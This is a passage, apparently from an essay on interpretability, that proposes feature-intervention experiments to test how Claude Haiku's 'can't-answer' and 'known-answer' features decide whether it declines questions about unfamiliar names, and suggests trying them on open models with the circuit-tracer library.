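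The same experiments could show whether the can't-answer features suppress the answer. These features might only raise the score of "I", without affecting the features that favour "Basketball". Haiku converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a higher score for "I" makes every other word less likely. That would be competition between two answers rather than repression as in the *lac* system. Measuring the basketball features while clamping the can't-answer features on would help to distinguish the two.

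Intervening on both groups of features at once would test whether the known-answer features matter only because they suppress the can't-answer features. On the Jordan prompt, an experimenter could remove both groups. If suppression is the known-answer features' only role, Haiku should say "Basketball" again. If it still gives odd answers, the known-answer features must also help in some other way, or the intervention has caused wider damage. On the Batkin prompt, the experimenter could activate the known-answer features while holding the can't-answer features at their usual level. If Haiku still invented a sport, the known-answer features would have to be doing something other than suppressing the can't-answer features.

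Researchers could run a rewiring test in which a feature for French text, rather than one for familiar names, suppresses the can't-answer features. Haiku should then try to answer a French question about Batkin but decline an English question about Jordan. Chat training may have done something similar when it connected Gemma's detector of unfamiliar names to declining, but it also changed many other weights.

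Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot run these tests on it. They could try them on an open model with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a software library for finding and testing circuits made of features. They would first have to show that the open model has a similar default, since it could decline questions by a different mechanism.
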